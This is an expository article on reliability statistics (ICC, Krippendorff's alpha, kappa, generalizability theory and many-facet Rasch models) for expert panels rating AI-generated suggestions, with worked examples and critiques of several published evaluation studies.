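Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure. One good reason to use it is that it works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which is useful when experts skip suggestions outside their field. But the analyst has to choose how to measure the distance between ratings. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the scores as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numbers.

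### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) builds on the score model from the first section. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the quality of the suggestions, and not from the raters' severity or the remainder. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, with a small correction for sample size.)

The calculation starts with three "mean squares":

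- Suggestions: the four averages are 4, 3, 3 and 2, and their squared distances from 3 add up to 2. Multiply by the three raters and divide by one less than the number of suggestions: 2 × 3 / 3 = 2.
- Raters: the three averages are 4, 3 and 2, and their squared distances also add up to 2. Multiply by the four suggestions and divide by one less than the number of raters: 2 × 4 / 2 = 4.
- Remainders: four of the twelve are +1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Their squares add up to 4, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives 0.67.

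Even equally good suggestions would have slightly different average scores because of the remainders, so the calculation subtracts their contribution. The estimated variance is (2 − 0.67) / 3 = 0.44 for quality, (4 − 0.67) / 4 = 0.83 for severity, and 0.67 for the remainder. In this table, differences in raters' severity affect the scores more than differences in the suggestions' quality.

The ICC then depends on two choices. An ICC for absolute agreement includes differences in rater severity as error, while an ICC for consistency excludes them. Either type can describe one rater's scores or the average of k raters' scores, and for an average the error is divided by k.

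| | One rater | Average of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.67) = 0.40 | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.67/3) = 0.67 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.83 + 0.67) = 0.23 | 0.44 / (0.44 + 1.50/3) = 0.47 |

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) is the classic guide to these choices. In its notation, ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) measure absolute agreement, and ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) measure consistency. In its example, four judges each rate six targets, and the six forms of the ICC range from 0.17 to 0.91 on the same 24 ratings. Most of the gap between consistency and agreement comes from differences in the judges' severity, since one judge averages 7.67 and another 2.5.

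The right form of ICC depends on how people will use the scores. A fixed threshold, such as the hospital's 4 or higher, calls for absolute agreement. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) similarly uses ICC(2,1) because a benchmark needs judges who give the same scores, not just the same ranking. Consistency is enough for comparing suggestions that the same people rated.

The choice between reporting the reliability of one rater and that of the average also depends on how the ratings will be used. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) advises researchers who plan to rely on one rater in practice to report the single-rater figure, even if several people took part in the reliability study. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. The researcher reported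 a reliability of 0.90 for the average of the 30, but interpreted her findings as if they applied to single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30.

Researchers also have to say whether their raters are "random", meaning a sample from a larger population, or "fixed", meaning the only raters of interest. Koo and Li use the same formulas for both, so the choice changes only how the result is interpreted. A result for fixed raters does not apply to anyone else. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. That seems right for expert ratings of AI suggestions, since readers of these studies rarely want to know only about those particular experts.

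If a different group of experts rates each suggestion, severity can't be separated from the remainder, and the analyst needs another form, ICC(1,1), which would be 0.10 for the table above. When every expert has rated every suggestion, Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all the single-rater forms and comparing them. A consistency figure well above the agreement figure, such as 0.40 against 0.23 here, is a sign that some raters are harsher than others.

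### When nearly all scores are alike

Raters can agree on almost everything and still get a coefficient near zero. Gwet gives an example in which two raters mark 125 people as positive or negative. Both raters mark the same 118 people (94.4%) as positive. They disagree on the other seven, with one rater marking two of them negative and the other rater marking the remaining five negative. Kappa is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.94.

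Gwet regards the low value as a paradox and a fault in kappa. It is a fault if the aim is to find out how often a second rater would give the same answer. But suppose the two raters are experts checking AI answers for invented facts, and "negative" means they found one. They have never flagged the same answer, which should worry anyone relying on them to catch fabrications, and kappa reflects this better than AC1 does. AC1 is also based on the assumption that lopsided answers indicate little guessing, so two raters who ticked "no fabrication" every time without reading would get a perfect 1. It is safest to publish the four counts (118, 5, 2 and 0) along with any coefficient.

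The ICC is just as sensitive to the range of quality. Suppose the remainders have a variance of 0.5 whatever the experts rate. If the suggestions differ widely in quality, with a variance of 1.5, the consistency of one rater is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If they are nearly equal, with a variance of 0.125, it is 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.20, although the experts are equally careful in both cases. A team can raise its ICC by adding a few obviously terrible suggestions. To avoid this, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* excludes two reference answers from its agreement statistics because they were too easy to tell apart.

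*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) provides a real example, though the experts rated human conversations rather than AI output. Medical students counselled an actor playing a parent who was hesitant about vaccinating a baby, and communication experts rated each student's overall performance from 1 to 5. Four experts rated five of the sessions and two rated a sixth, giving 31 pairs of scores. The two scores were within one point of each other in 94% of pairs but matched exactly in only 42%, and alpha was 0.24.

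Hallmen and André blame the low alpha on the narrow spread of quality in those six sessions. Experts from the same group had reached ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on other sessions, which supports this explanation. So does a second panel, in which four school counsellors rated 24 parent–teacher conversations:

| | Vaccination sessions | Parent–teacher sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score | 42% | 47% |
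| Within one point | 94% | 97% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The percentages are almost the same, but alpha is twice as high for the school counsellors, who used a four-point scale, which makes close scores a little easier to get. Their ICC for absolute agreement was 0.53 for one rater and 0.82 for the average of four. The 0.24 is a very rough estimate because there were only six vaccination sessions. Still, on a scale where most scores are 3 or 4, the coin-tossers would also get close to "94% within one point", even though that figure sounds excellent on its own.

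A low coefficient can occur because the material was alike or because the raters missed real differences, and the coefficient alone does not show which. In Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *How Far Are We?*, an automatic grader using a general rubric gave most mathematical modelling reports between about 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, and its ICC with human experts was 0.012. The grader seems to have caused the low ICC, because a second grader with criteria written for each problem reached 0.673 and its scores showed much larger differences in quality. The vaccination study has no such second measure, so the narrow spread is a plausible but unproven explanation for its low alpha.

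### Who decides what is "good"?

Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. They also write that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability". Domenic Cicchetti's older labels are more generous. *A Study on the Extraction and Analysis of a Large Set* (2017), a paper on eye movements during reading, summarises them as fair from 0.40, good from 0.60 and excellent from 0.75. An ICC of 0.86 is therefore good on Koo and Li's scale but excellent on Cicchetti's, and an ICC of 0.40 is poor on the first but fair on the second.

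Neither set of labels varies with the stakes of the decision. A single-rater reliability of 0.6 may be enough to compare two chatbots over hundreds of suggestions, but it is too low for deciding whether to adopt a single change to a drug alert.

The labels also don't show which coefficient was chosen. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so researchers who want to defend a protocol can look for the one that makes it look best. Eva, Noor and Tom's scores have a plain kappa of 0, but their ICC for consistency of the average is 0.67, which Koo and Li would call moderate.

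### A published ICC of 0.86

In their study of hospital alerts, Liu and colleagues report an ICC of 0.86 for their five clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.87) and call this good reliability. They measured consistency for the average of the raters, using a two-way mixed-effects model, which treats the raters as fixed. Many studies give less detail about the form of ICC they used. Consistency and averaging are reasonable choices for comparing ChatGPT's suggestions with human ones, because the study compares average scores from the same panel.

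For anyone planning to ask one clinician, though, 0.86 is the wrong number. The formula for the average can be turned around to give the reliability of one rater:

single-rater ICC = 0.86 / (5 − 4 × 0.86) = 0.86 / 1.56 = 0.55

Koo and Li would call that moderate. It also ignores severity, so the figure for absolute agreement is probably lower.

A more serious problem is that the article does not say how the ICC of 0.86 combined the eight statements on which each clinician rated the 65 suggestions. The researchers might have calculated it from one overall score per suggestion, which gives 65 units, or from every pair of suggestion and statement, which gives 520. The formula in Shrout and Fleiss gives an ICC of 0.86 for five raters a confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.91 with 65 units and about 0.84 to 0.88 with 520. The published interval is 0.04 wide, which fits 520 units much better.

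If the ICC did pool all eight statements, much of it may reflect differences between the statements rather than between the suggestions. Clinicians will mostly agree that they understand a suggestion and mostly disagree that it may contribute to bias, whatever the suggestion is. An ICC calculated across all 520 units would count this as a difference in "quality" that the raters reliably detect.

The published averages allow a rough estimate, not given in the article, of how large this effect could be. It assumes that the published standard deviations describe individual ratings. Suppose the clinicians did not agree at all about any particular one of ChatGPT's 36 suggestions, so that all the variation within a statement is noise.

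1. The average ratings for the eight statements are 3.9, 3.6, 2.7, 1.8, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7. Their variance is 0.87.
2. The standard deviations within the statements are 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. The average of their squares, which is the noise variance, is 1.17.
3. The reliability of the average of five raters is 0.87 / (0.87 + 1.17/5) = 0.79.

Reversing the scores for the three negative statements first, as Liu and colleagues did for their overall score, raises the result to 0.84. So a panel with no shared view of any suggestion could have come close to the published 0.86.

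The clinicians still seem to have agreed to some extent on which suggestions were useful. The article gives the spread of the five usefulness ratings for each of the 20 top-scoring suggestions, and the average variance within a suggestion is about 1.0. The variance of all usefulness ratings, across both human and AI suggestions, is about 2.0. If the other 45 suggestions were similar, differences between suggestions would account for about half the variance, and the reliability of one rater on usefulness would be around 0.5. This estimate is probably too high, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ.

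The article's supplement may give the units behind the 0.86, and the raw ratings would confirm them. Without the raw ratings, there isn't enough evidence to cite the figure as the reliability of the usefulness scores.

### What a study should report

Koo and Li ask researchers who report an ICC to name the software, the model, the type (one rater or an average) and the definition (consistency or absolute agreement), and to give a confidence interval. Studies have often left these details out. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that none of the studies that used the ICC correctly said which version they used.

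The hospital-alert study shows why researchers should state the units and how many there were, as well as describing the form completely. They should also report each criterion separately. If they need a coefficient for an overall score, they should calculate it from one overall score per suggestion. Treating several ratings of the same suggestion as independent makes a confidence interval too narrow. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* deals with a similar problem by resampling whole questions, so related verdicts stay together.

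Shrout and Fleiss recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rater and the average when a study uses averages but draws conclusions about individuals. This adds only one line, so it is worth doing in every study. Readers also need the distribution of scores. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) recommends reporting it when many scores are at the top or bottom of a short scale. A count of how often raters used each score would be equally useful when most of them choose 3 or 4. The report should also include missing ratings and any reasons the raters gave for them. Publishing the full table of ratings, without names, would let readers calculate whatever coefficient they prefer.

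A short report on Eva, Noor and Tom's ratings might read: "Three raters each scored all four suggestions from 1 to 5. Six of the twelve scores were 3s. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.23 for one rater and 0.47 for the average of three. The ICC for consistency was 0.40 for one rater (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.94) and 0.67 for the average of three." The interval runs from worse than chance to excellent, so four suggestions are far too few to say how reliable these raters are. Koo and Li's rule of thumb is to use at least 30 varied items and at least three raters.

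## What a small panel can support

Three raters scoring 30 suggestions, Koo and Li's minimum for a reliability study, can sometimes show which of two chatbots writes better suggestions, but they usually can't show how good either one is. Adding raters and adding suggestions reduce different kinds of error, so a team with limited expert hours has to know which error could make its claim wrong.

### How many raters one suggestion needs

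When several experts score a suggestion, some of their errors cancel out in the average. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of that average:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the single-rater reliability and k is the number of raters. The formula comes from splitting the variance of one rater's scores into two parts. If the total variance is 1, r of it comes from quality and 1 − r from error. Averaging the scores of k raters keeps the quality variance the same and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

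Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one AI played the counsellor and another the client. For empathy, the single-rater reliability was 0.20 and the reliability of the average was 0.79. The formula gives the same result:

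15 × 0.20 / (1 + 14 × 0.20) = 3 / 3.8 = 0.79

This match doesn't show that 15 experts would be that reliable, because the ICC for an average is calculated with the same formula. Each session had between eight and ten ratings rather than 15, and for nine raters the formula gives 0.69. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that the 0.79 does not describe the averages they used.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

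k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

| Single-rater reliability | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |

These numbers are imprecise because r is an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the counsellors' r of 0.20 ran from 0.10 to 0.39, so the number of raters needed to reach 0.80 could be anywhere from 7 to 36.

Adding raters is sometimes the wrong way to fix low reliability. The counselling experts also rated how well the AI counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing. The single-rater reliability was 0.03, and reaching 0.80 would take about 130 experts. Reliability was probably this low because the simulated clients hardly ever argued, so there was little to rate. Writing clients who argue more would be cheaper than recruiting that many experts.

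The formula also assumes that the extra raters are about as good as the first ones and make independent errors. Extra raters don't correct an error that the whole profession shares, like the one the cardiologists made in 1985.

### What more suggestions add

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all error as one quantity. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation by source. As Kishore explains, an analyst first estimates how much variance comes from each source, then uses these estimates to predict the error of untried designs.

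Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the variance is 0.3 for the quality of one chatbot's suggestions, 0.2 for rater severity and 0.5 for the remainder. If k raters all score the same n suggestions, the error variance of the chatbot's mean score is

0.3/n + 0.2/k + 0.5/(n × k)

The first term reflects chance in which suggestions the chatbot wrote, and the second reflects chance in which raters the team hired. The third shrinks as the total number of ratings grows. With three raters and 30 suggestions, the sum is 0.010 + 0.067 + 0.006 = 0.082, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.29.

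| Raters | Suggestions | Total ratings | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 360 | 1,080 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.24 |

Giving the panel of three twelve times as many suggestions barely makes its average rating more precise, because differences in the raters' severity add 0.067 to the variance of that average however many suggestions they rate. If they give the chatbot an average of 3.8, three other experts could easily give it 3.5 or 4.1. Ten raters produce a more precise average, even with the same 90 ratings in total.

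### When the same raters score two systems

Most studies want to compare systems, and then the calculation changes. As with two suggestions, severity cancels if the same people score both chatbots. With n different suggestions from each chatbot, the error variance of the difference is

2 × (0.3/n + 0.5/(n × k))

For three raters, the standard error is now 0.18 with 30 suggestions per chatbot and 0.05 with 360, so more suggestions are well worth having. If a separate panel of three scored each chatbot, the standard errors would be 0.41 and 0.37. (When both chatbots answer the same tasks, the error usually falls further, because a hard task lowers both scores.)

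In the counselling study, each expert who took on a client read that client's sessions with all three versions of the AI counsellor. In one version, GPT-4-turbo had a single-sentence instruction to be supportive; in another, it had detailed instructions to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. The experts rated the detailed version 0.80 points higher for overall quality (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16), even though the single-rater reliability for overall quality was only 0.25. Unreliable scores for individual sessions can still support a clear comparison if the difference is large and the same people judge both versions. Each version had only six sessions, though, so new conversations might show a different gap.

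Severity cancels only if each rater is equally severe towards both chatbots. Suppose one chatbot writes in bullet points, which Tom finds lazy and Eva finds clear. Their preferences affect their ratings of every suggestion it writes, so adding more suggestions won't average them out. If raters' preference for one chatbot over the other has a variance of 0.1, it adds 0.1/k to the error variance of the difference with k raters. For three raters and 360 suggestions per chatbot, the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.19. Ten raters with 30 suggestions per chatbot would give a standard error of 0.18 with less than a third of the ratings.

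### When experts score different suggestions

A crossed design takes a lot of expert time because every expert has to read every suggestion. In a split design, each expert scores a different share of the suggestions, which gives a more precise estimate of a chatbot's mean for the same number of ratings. If ten raters each score the same nine suggestions, the standard error is 0.24. If they each score nine different ones, the 90 ratings cover 90 suggestions and the error variance is 0.3/90 + 0.2/10 + 0.5/90, for a standard error of 0.17. But the split ratings can't be used to calculate how well the raters agree, and the score of any one suggestion depends heavily on who read it.

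The best evidence on how to divide the work among raters comes from translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators, three per text, mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. They simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a second study agreed with every significant difference in the first. For English–German, giving one translator all the systems' versions of the same text roughly doubled the rate of agreement compared with assigning translations at random. Giving each translator an equal number from every system, but from different texts, also helped, though generally less. We would expect this if translators differ in general severity and in how they react to particular texts.

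Riley and colleagues also found that one rating each for a set of texts gave more stable rankings than two ratings each for half as many texts. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* In their simulations, even five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and on a fixed budget, collecting up to 100 ratings on each of fewer items sometimes worked better.

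The two studies addressed different questions. Homan and colleagues fitted their simulations to ratings of offensive and toxic posts, and judged an AI model by how closely its responses matched people's. Offensiveness is subjective, so it takes many ratings to find out what people think of even one post. The translation result is the better guide for a team that wants to rank systems with trained experts. But the translators followed a detailed procedure for marking errors, and experts who rate the novelty of research ideas may disagree much more.

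#### Six experts and five proposals each

A study of AI-written research proposals shows which comparisons a split design can support. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) compared five AI workflows (multi-step procedures) for generating proposals. Six experts each rated five anonymized proposals from 0 to 5 for novelty, feasibility and impact.

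The article gives conflicting accounts of who rated which proposals. It states that each proposal received six ratings. But it also states that experts received proposals from their own field, and its results by field list one expert in each of four fields and two in the fifth. The published averages exactly fit the second account, in which each expert rated one proposal from each workflow, all in their own field.

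| Workflow | AI | Multi-agent AI | Biotech | Climate | Industry (2 experts) | Mean novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflection | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 |
| Sakana AI v2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| GPT Deep Research | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.83 |
| Google Co-Scientist | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.17 |

Every expert scored all five workflows, so differences in how harshly they score cancel out when we compare workflows. The reflection workflow, in which a model criticizes and revises its own draft, came last by more than a point, and all but the AI expert gave it low marks. That result is believable, although it rests on one proposal per field. The order of the other four workflows is not believable because the gaps are too easily erased. Google Co-Scientist leads GPT Deep Research by 0.34, which is two points in total across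 six experts, so a single expert changing their mind could eliminate the lead.

Comparing columns is harder because a different expert rated each field's proposals. Saraogi and colleagues call the variation between fields a central finding and suggest that it reflects how well AI training data covers each field. Climate proposals averaged 4.0 for novelty and biotech proposals 3.2, but the gap could simply mean that the biotech expert is stricter. If the variances were the same as in the chatbot example, the standard error of this gap would be 0.85, slightly more than the gap. More proposals per field would hardly help. The study needed several experts in each field, preferably including some who could judge two fields.

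### Correcting for severity afterwards

If different raters have scored different suggestions, an analyst can try to adjust the scores for each rater's severity. The simplest way is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide the results by the spread of those scores. Riley and colleagues found that this made rankings more stable, especially when the work had been badly divided among raters. But this correction treats low quality as severity. If one rater happened to receive the worst suggestions, it raises the average score of those suggestions to match everyone else's.

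A many-facet Rasch model avoids this by using suggestions that raters have in common. It takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and Michael Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use,

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives score k, say a 4, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score below it, a 3. The right side contains the quality of the suggestion (θ), the difficulty of the criterion (δ), the severity of the rater (ρ) and the difficulty of the step from 3 to 4 for that rater (τ_k). If θ is 1 and the rest are 0, the logarithm is 1 and a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. If the rater's severity were 1 instead, the two scores would be equally likely. The step terms also show which raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit that a simple average cannot correct.

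*Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* examines an exercise in which candidates for management jobs work through mock paperwork. It reports severities for five raters, ranging from −1.01 to −0.33 on this logarithmic scale. The most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were therefore about twice those of the most severe rater.

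Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of them received many of its scores from a severe rater who kept to the middle of the scale, so some upward correction makes sense. But the researchers fitted the model separately for each source and describe no step that puts the results on a common scale, so the new ranking could be partly a product of the method. They call the work a proof of concept.

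#### Why raters need to overlap

If Tom scores only suggestion A and Eva scores only D, no model can separate the difference in their severity from the difference between the suggestions. The two raters need to be linked by a chain of shared suggestions. Suppose Tom scores A and B, Noor scores B and C, and Eva scores C and D, with the same scores as in the earlier table. Tom and Noor both give B a 3, so they look equally severe. Noor gives C a 3 and Eva gives it a 5, so Eva looks two points more lenient. Subtracting two points from Eva's 3 for D leaves 1, which is two points below Tom's 3 for A.

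That answer is right only because two errors cancel. The full table shows that Tom is a point harsher than Noor and Eva a point more lenient, so the chain gets both gaps wrong. With only one shared suggestion per link, a single unusual rating shifts the estimate for every rater further along the chain. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that the accuracy of such links depends heavily on the number of shared raters and tasks.

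Even large datasets can split into unconnected groups. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* reports a Rasch analysis of 142,030 marks from a British examination for physicians. The full dataset was connected, but the marks from two consecutive sittings split into 19 separate groups, and examiners in different groups could not be compared. Planning who rates whom prevents this. In *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, each teacher rated only six candidates, but ten teachers rated each candidate, under a scheme the researchers designed in advance to create enough links.

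The usual models also treat a rater's severity as constant, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes as potentially unrealistic. A pharmacist may be strict about drug names and lenient about workflow, or grow harsher over an afternoon. More flexible models can account for some of this variation, but they need more data than a handful of experts will provide. With a small panel, it is better for every expert to score every suggestion. A Rasch model then ranks the suggestions in the same order as their raw scores, because the same raters scored each one, and is mainly useful for identifying severe raters.

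### Ninety ratings are not ninety opinions

Three raters who score 30 suggestions produce 90 ratings. A standard formula that treats these ratings as independent gives the chatbot's mean a standard error of 0.11, but the correct figure in the example above is 0.29. With 360 suggestions, the formula is even further off, giving 0.03 instead of 0.26, because it counts every new rating from Tom as if it came from a new person.

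Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used crowd ratings to measure the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two systems, one of which matched the human ratings better, and tested the difference using 5,000 ratings. The p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the systems were equally good, was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they kept track. In a dataset of social media comments, some comparisons needed 2,500 ratings to reach significance instead of 500. These simulations could draw on far more people than an expert panel has, so the error from ignoring who gave each rating is probably larger with three raters.

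Repeated comparisons by the same person also affect expert studies. Only 15 counselling experts made the 54 comparisons between the detailed and the simple instructions. For the handling of clients' arguments against change, the detailed version led by 0.33 (interval 0.00 to 0.66) in an analysis that ignored who made each comparison. When Kiuchi and colleagues allowed for repeated comparisons by the same expert, the lead was 0.24 (interval −0.26 to 0.73). The detailed version's advantage in overall quality held up under both analyses.

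A simple check is to calculate the gap between two systems separately for each rater. Suppose three raters favour the same chatbot by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points. The average is 0.6, and a confidence interval based on these three numbers runs from 0.35 to 0.85. If the gaps are 0, 0.3 and 1.5, the average is still 0.6, but most of it comes from one rater, and the interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.6. This check ignores chance variation in which suggestions the raters saw, so the main analysis should allow for variation between suggestions as well as between raters, which a mixed-effects model can do.

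### Would other experts agree?

The severity term, 0.2/k, applies only when the raters are treated as a random sample of experts. If a team cares only about its own three raters, their average over 360 suggestions has a standard error of 0.04. As an estimate of the average rating experts in general would give, it has a standard error of 0.26. Kishore makes the same distinction for a panel of three AI graders, using simulated data. The reliability of their average was 0.98 as a measure of those three graders' scores and 0.93 as a measure of the scores similar graders would give.

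A small panel also can't reliably estimate how much its own experts differ in severity. In the same simulation, the estimated variance in severity between the three graders was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 4.14. For a team with three experts using the formulas above, variances from earlier studies of similar material with more raters would be a better basis for planning than its own estimate.

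Even a good estimate is calculated as if the panel were a random sample of experts, which it almost never is. Kiuchi and colleagues recruited through networks of practitioners of motivational interviewing, a particular style of counselling, and several of them were among the raters. Counsellors from another tradition might object to things that this panel liked. Five clinicians who trained at the same hospital may share habits that make them agree with each other more than with outsiders, which raises the panel's reliability and hides how unrepresentative it is. Adding a few raters from a different institution would reveal more about this than adding the same number from the same hospital.

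## Why trained experts disagree

When one expert rates a suggestion 4 and another rates it 2, the difference may come from mistakes, such as skipping a sentence or rating while tired. The average is then probably better than either score, and more raters will improve it further. But both experts may have read the suggestion carefully and applied different professional standards. Averaging then produces a 3 that neither would defend and hides their disagreement about what a good suggestion is.

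In its example of the two judges, the book *Noise* calls differences in severity "level noise", lasting personal patterns "stable pattern noise", and the effects of a bad day "occasion noise". *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to doctors. Occasion noise is always error, but a steady severity or a stable pattern may be a considered standard, even though both are called noise.

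Occasion noise can be large even among specialists. One of the 14 studies that Dlugos and colleagues reviewed asked surgeons about the same situations at different times, and at least a fifth of the answers changed on 12 of its 19 cases. Neither of the two main studies below had experts rate anything twice, so their evidence on error and standards is indirect.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

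In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 responses. In a 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists went through the scales, rated examples and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 responses on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written them. Each criterion had a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description of every level.

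| Criterion | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
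| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These single-rater figures are poor by the usual labels. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. A narrow spread in quality may partly explain this, since most of the means are close to 4, but it can't explain why Rater A averaged 1.69 points higher than Rater C on boundaries.

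Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement on dangerous topics. Scores for responses about suicidal thoughts differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The difference of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26) is probably real, but small on a five-point scale. According to the article's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but the results show marginally more disagreement for hallucinations than for suicidal thoughts.

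### One rater's 332 twos

Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 on boundaries. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Fatigue or carelessness are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

The interviews held after the ratings offer an explanation. Rater C gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or what help they can get, so Rater C wanted the reminder every time. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

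Jafari and colleagues describe the outlooks of three psychiatrists. Rater A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another. The researchers conclude that these philosophies are coherent but incompatible, and that better measurement would not make the raters agree.

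The interviews support this conclusion best for boundaries, where the stated standard closely matches the scores. They are weaker evidence for the other criteria. The interviewers asked the psychiatrists why their ratings had differed, and people can easily find a principle to justify what they have already done.

The wording of the scale also seems to have contributed. A 4 on boundaries required "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted", while a 2 combined having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that recommends seeing a doctor and doesn't diagnose anything, but never mentions that it comes from an AI, fits neither description. Rater A seems to have rounded such responses up and Rater C down.

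Three yes-or-no questions might have worked better: whether the response says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help when needed, and whether it diagnoses the user. Raters A and C would probably have given the same answers most of the time. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder matters, but the researchers could have recorded that disagreement once instead of as 332 low scores.

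### What the negative alpha means

Alpha can be negative even when raters agree about which suggestions are better, if some raters are harsher than others. Suppose Eva gives four suggestions 5, 4, 5 and 4, and Tom gives them 3, 2, 3 and 2. They rank the suggestions identically, but Tom is always two points harsher. Jafari and colleagues interpreted the alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, but a difference in severity could also explain a negative value.

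- The squared difference between their scores is 4 for every suggestion, so the observed disagreement is 4.
- The eight scores form 28 pairs, whose squared differences total 80, so the expected disagreement is 80/28 = 2.86.
- Alpha is 1 − 4/2.86 = −0.40.

The ICC for consistency, which ignores severity, would be a perfect 1.

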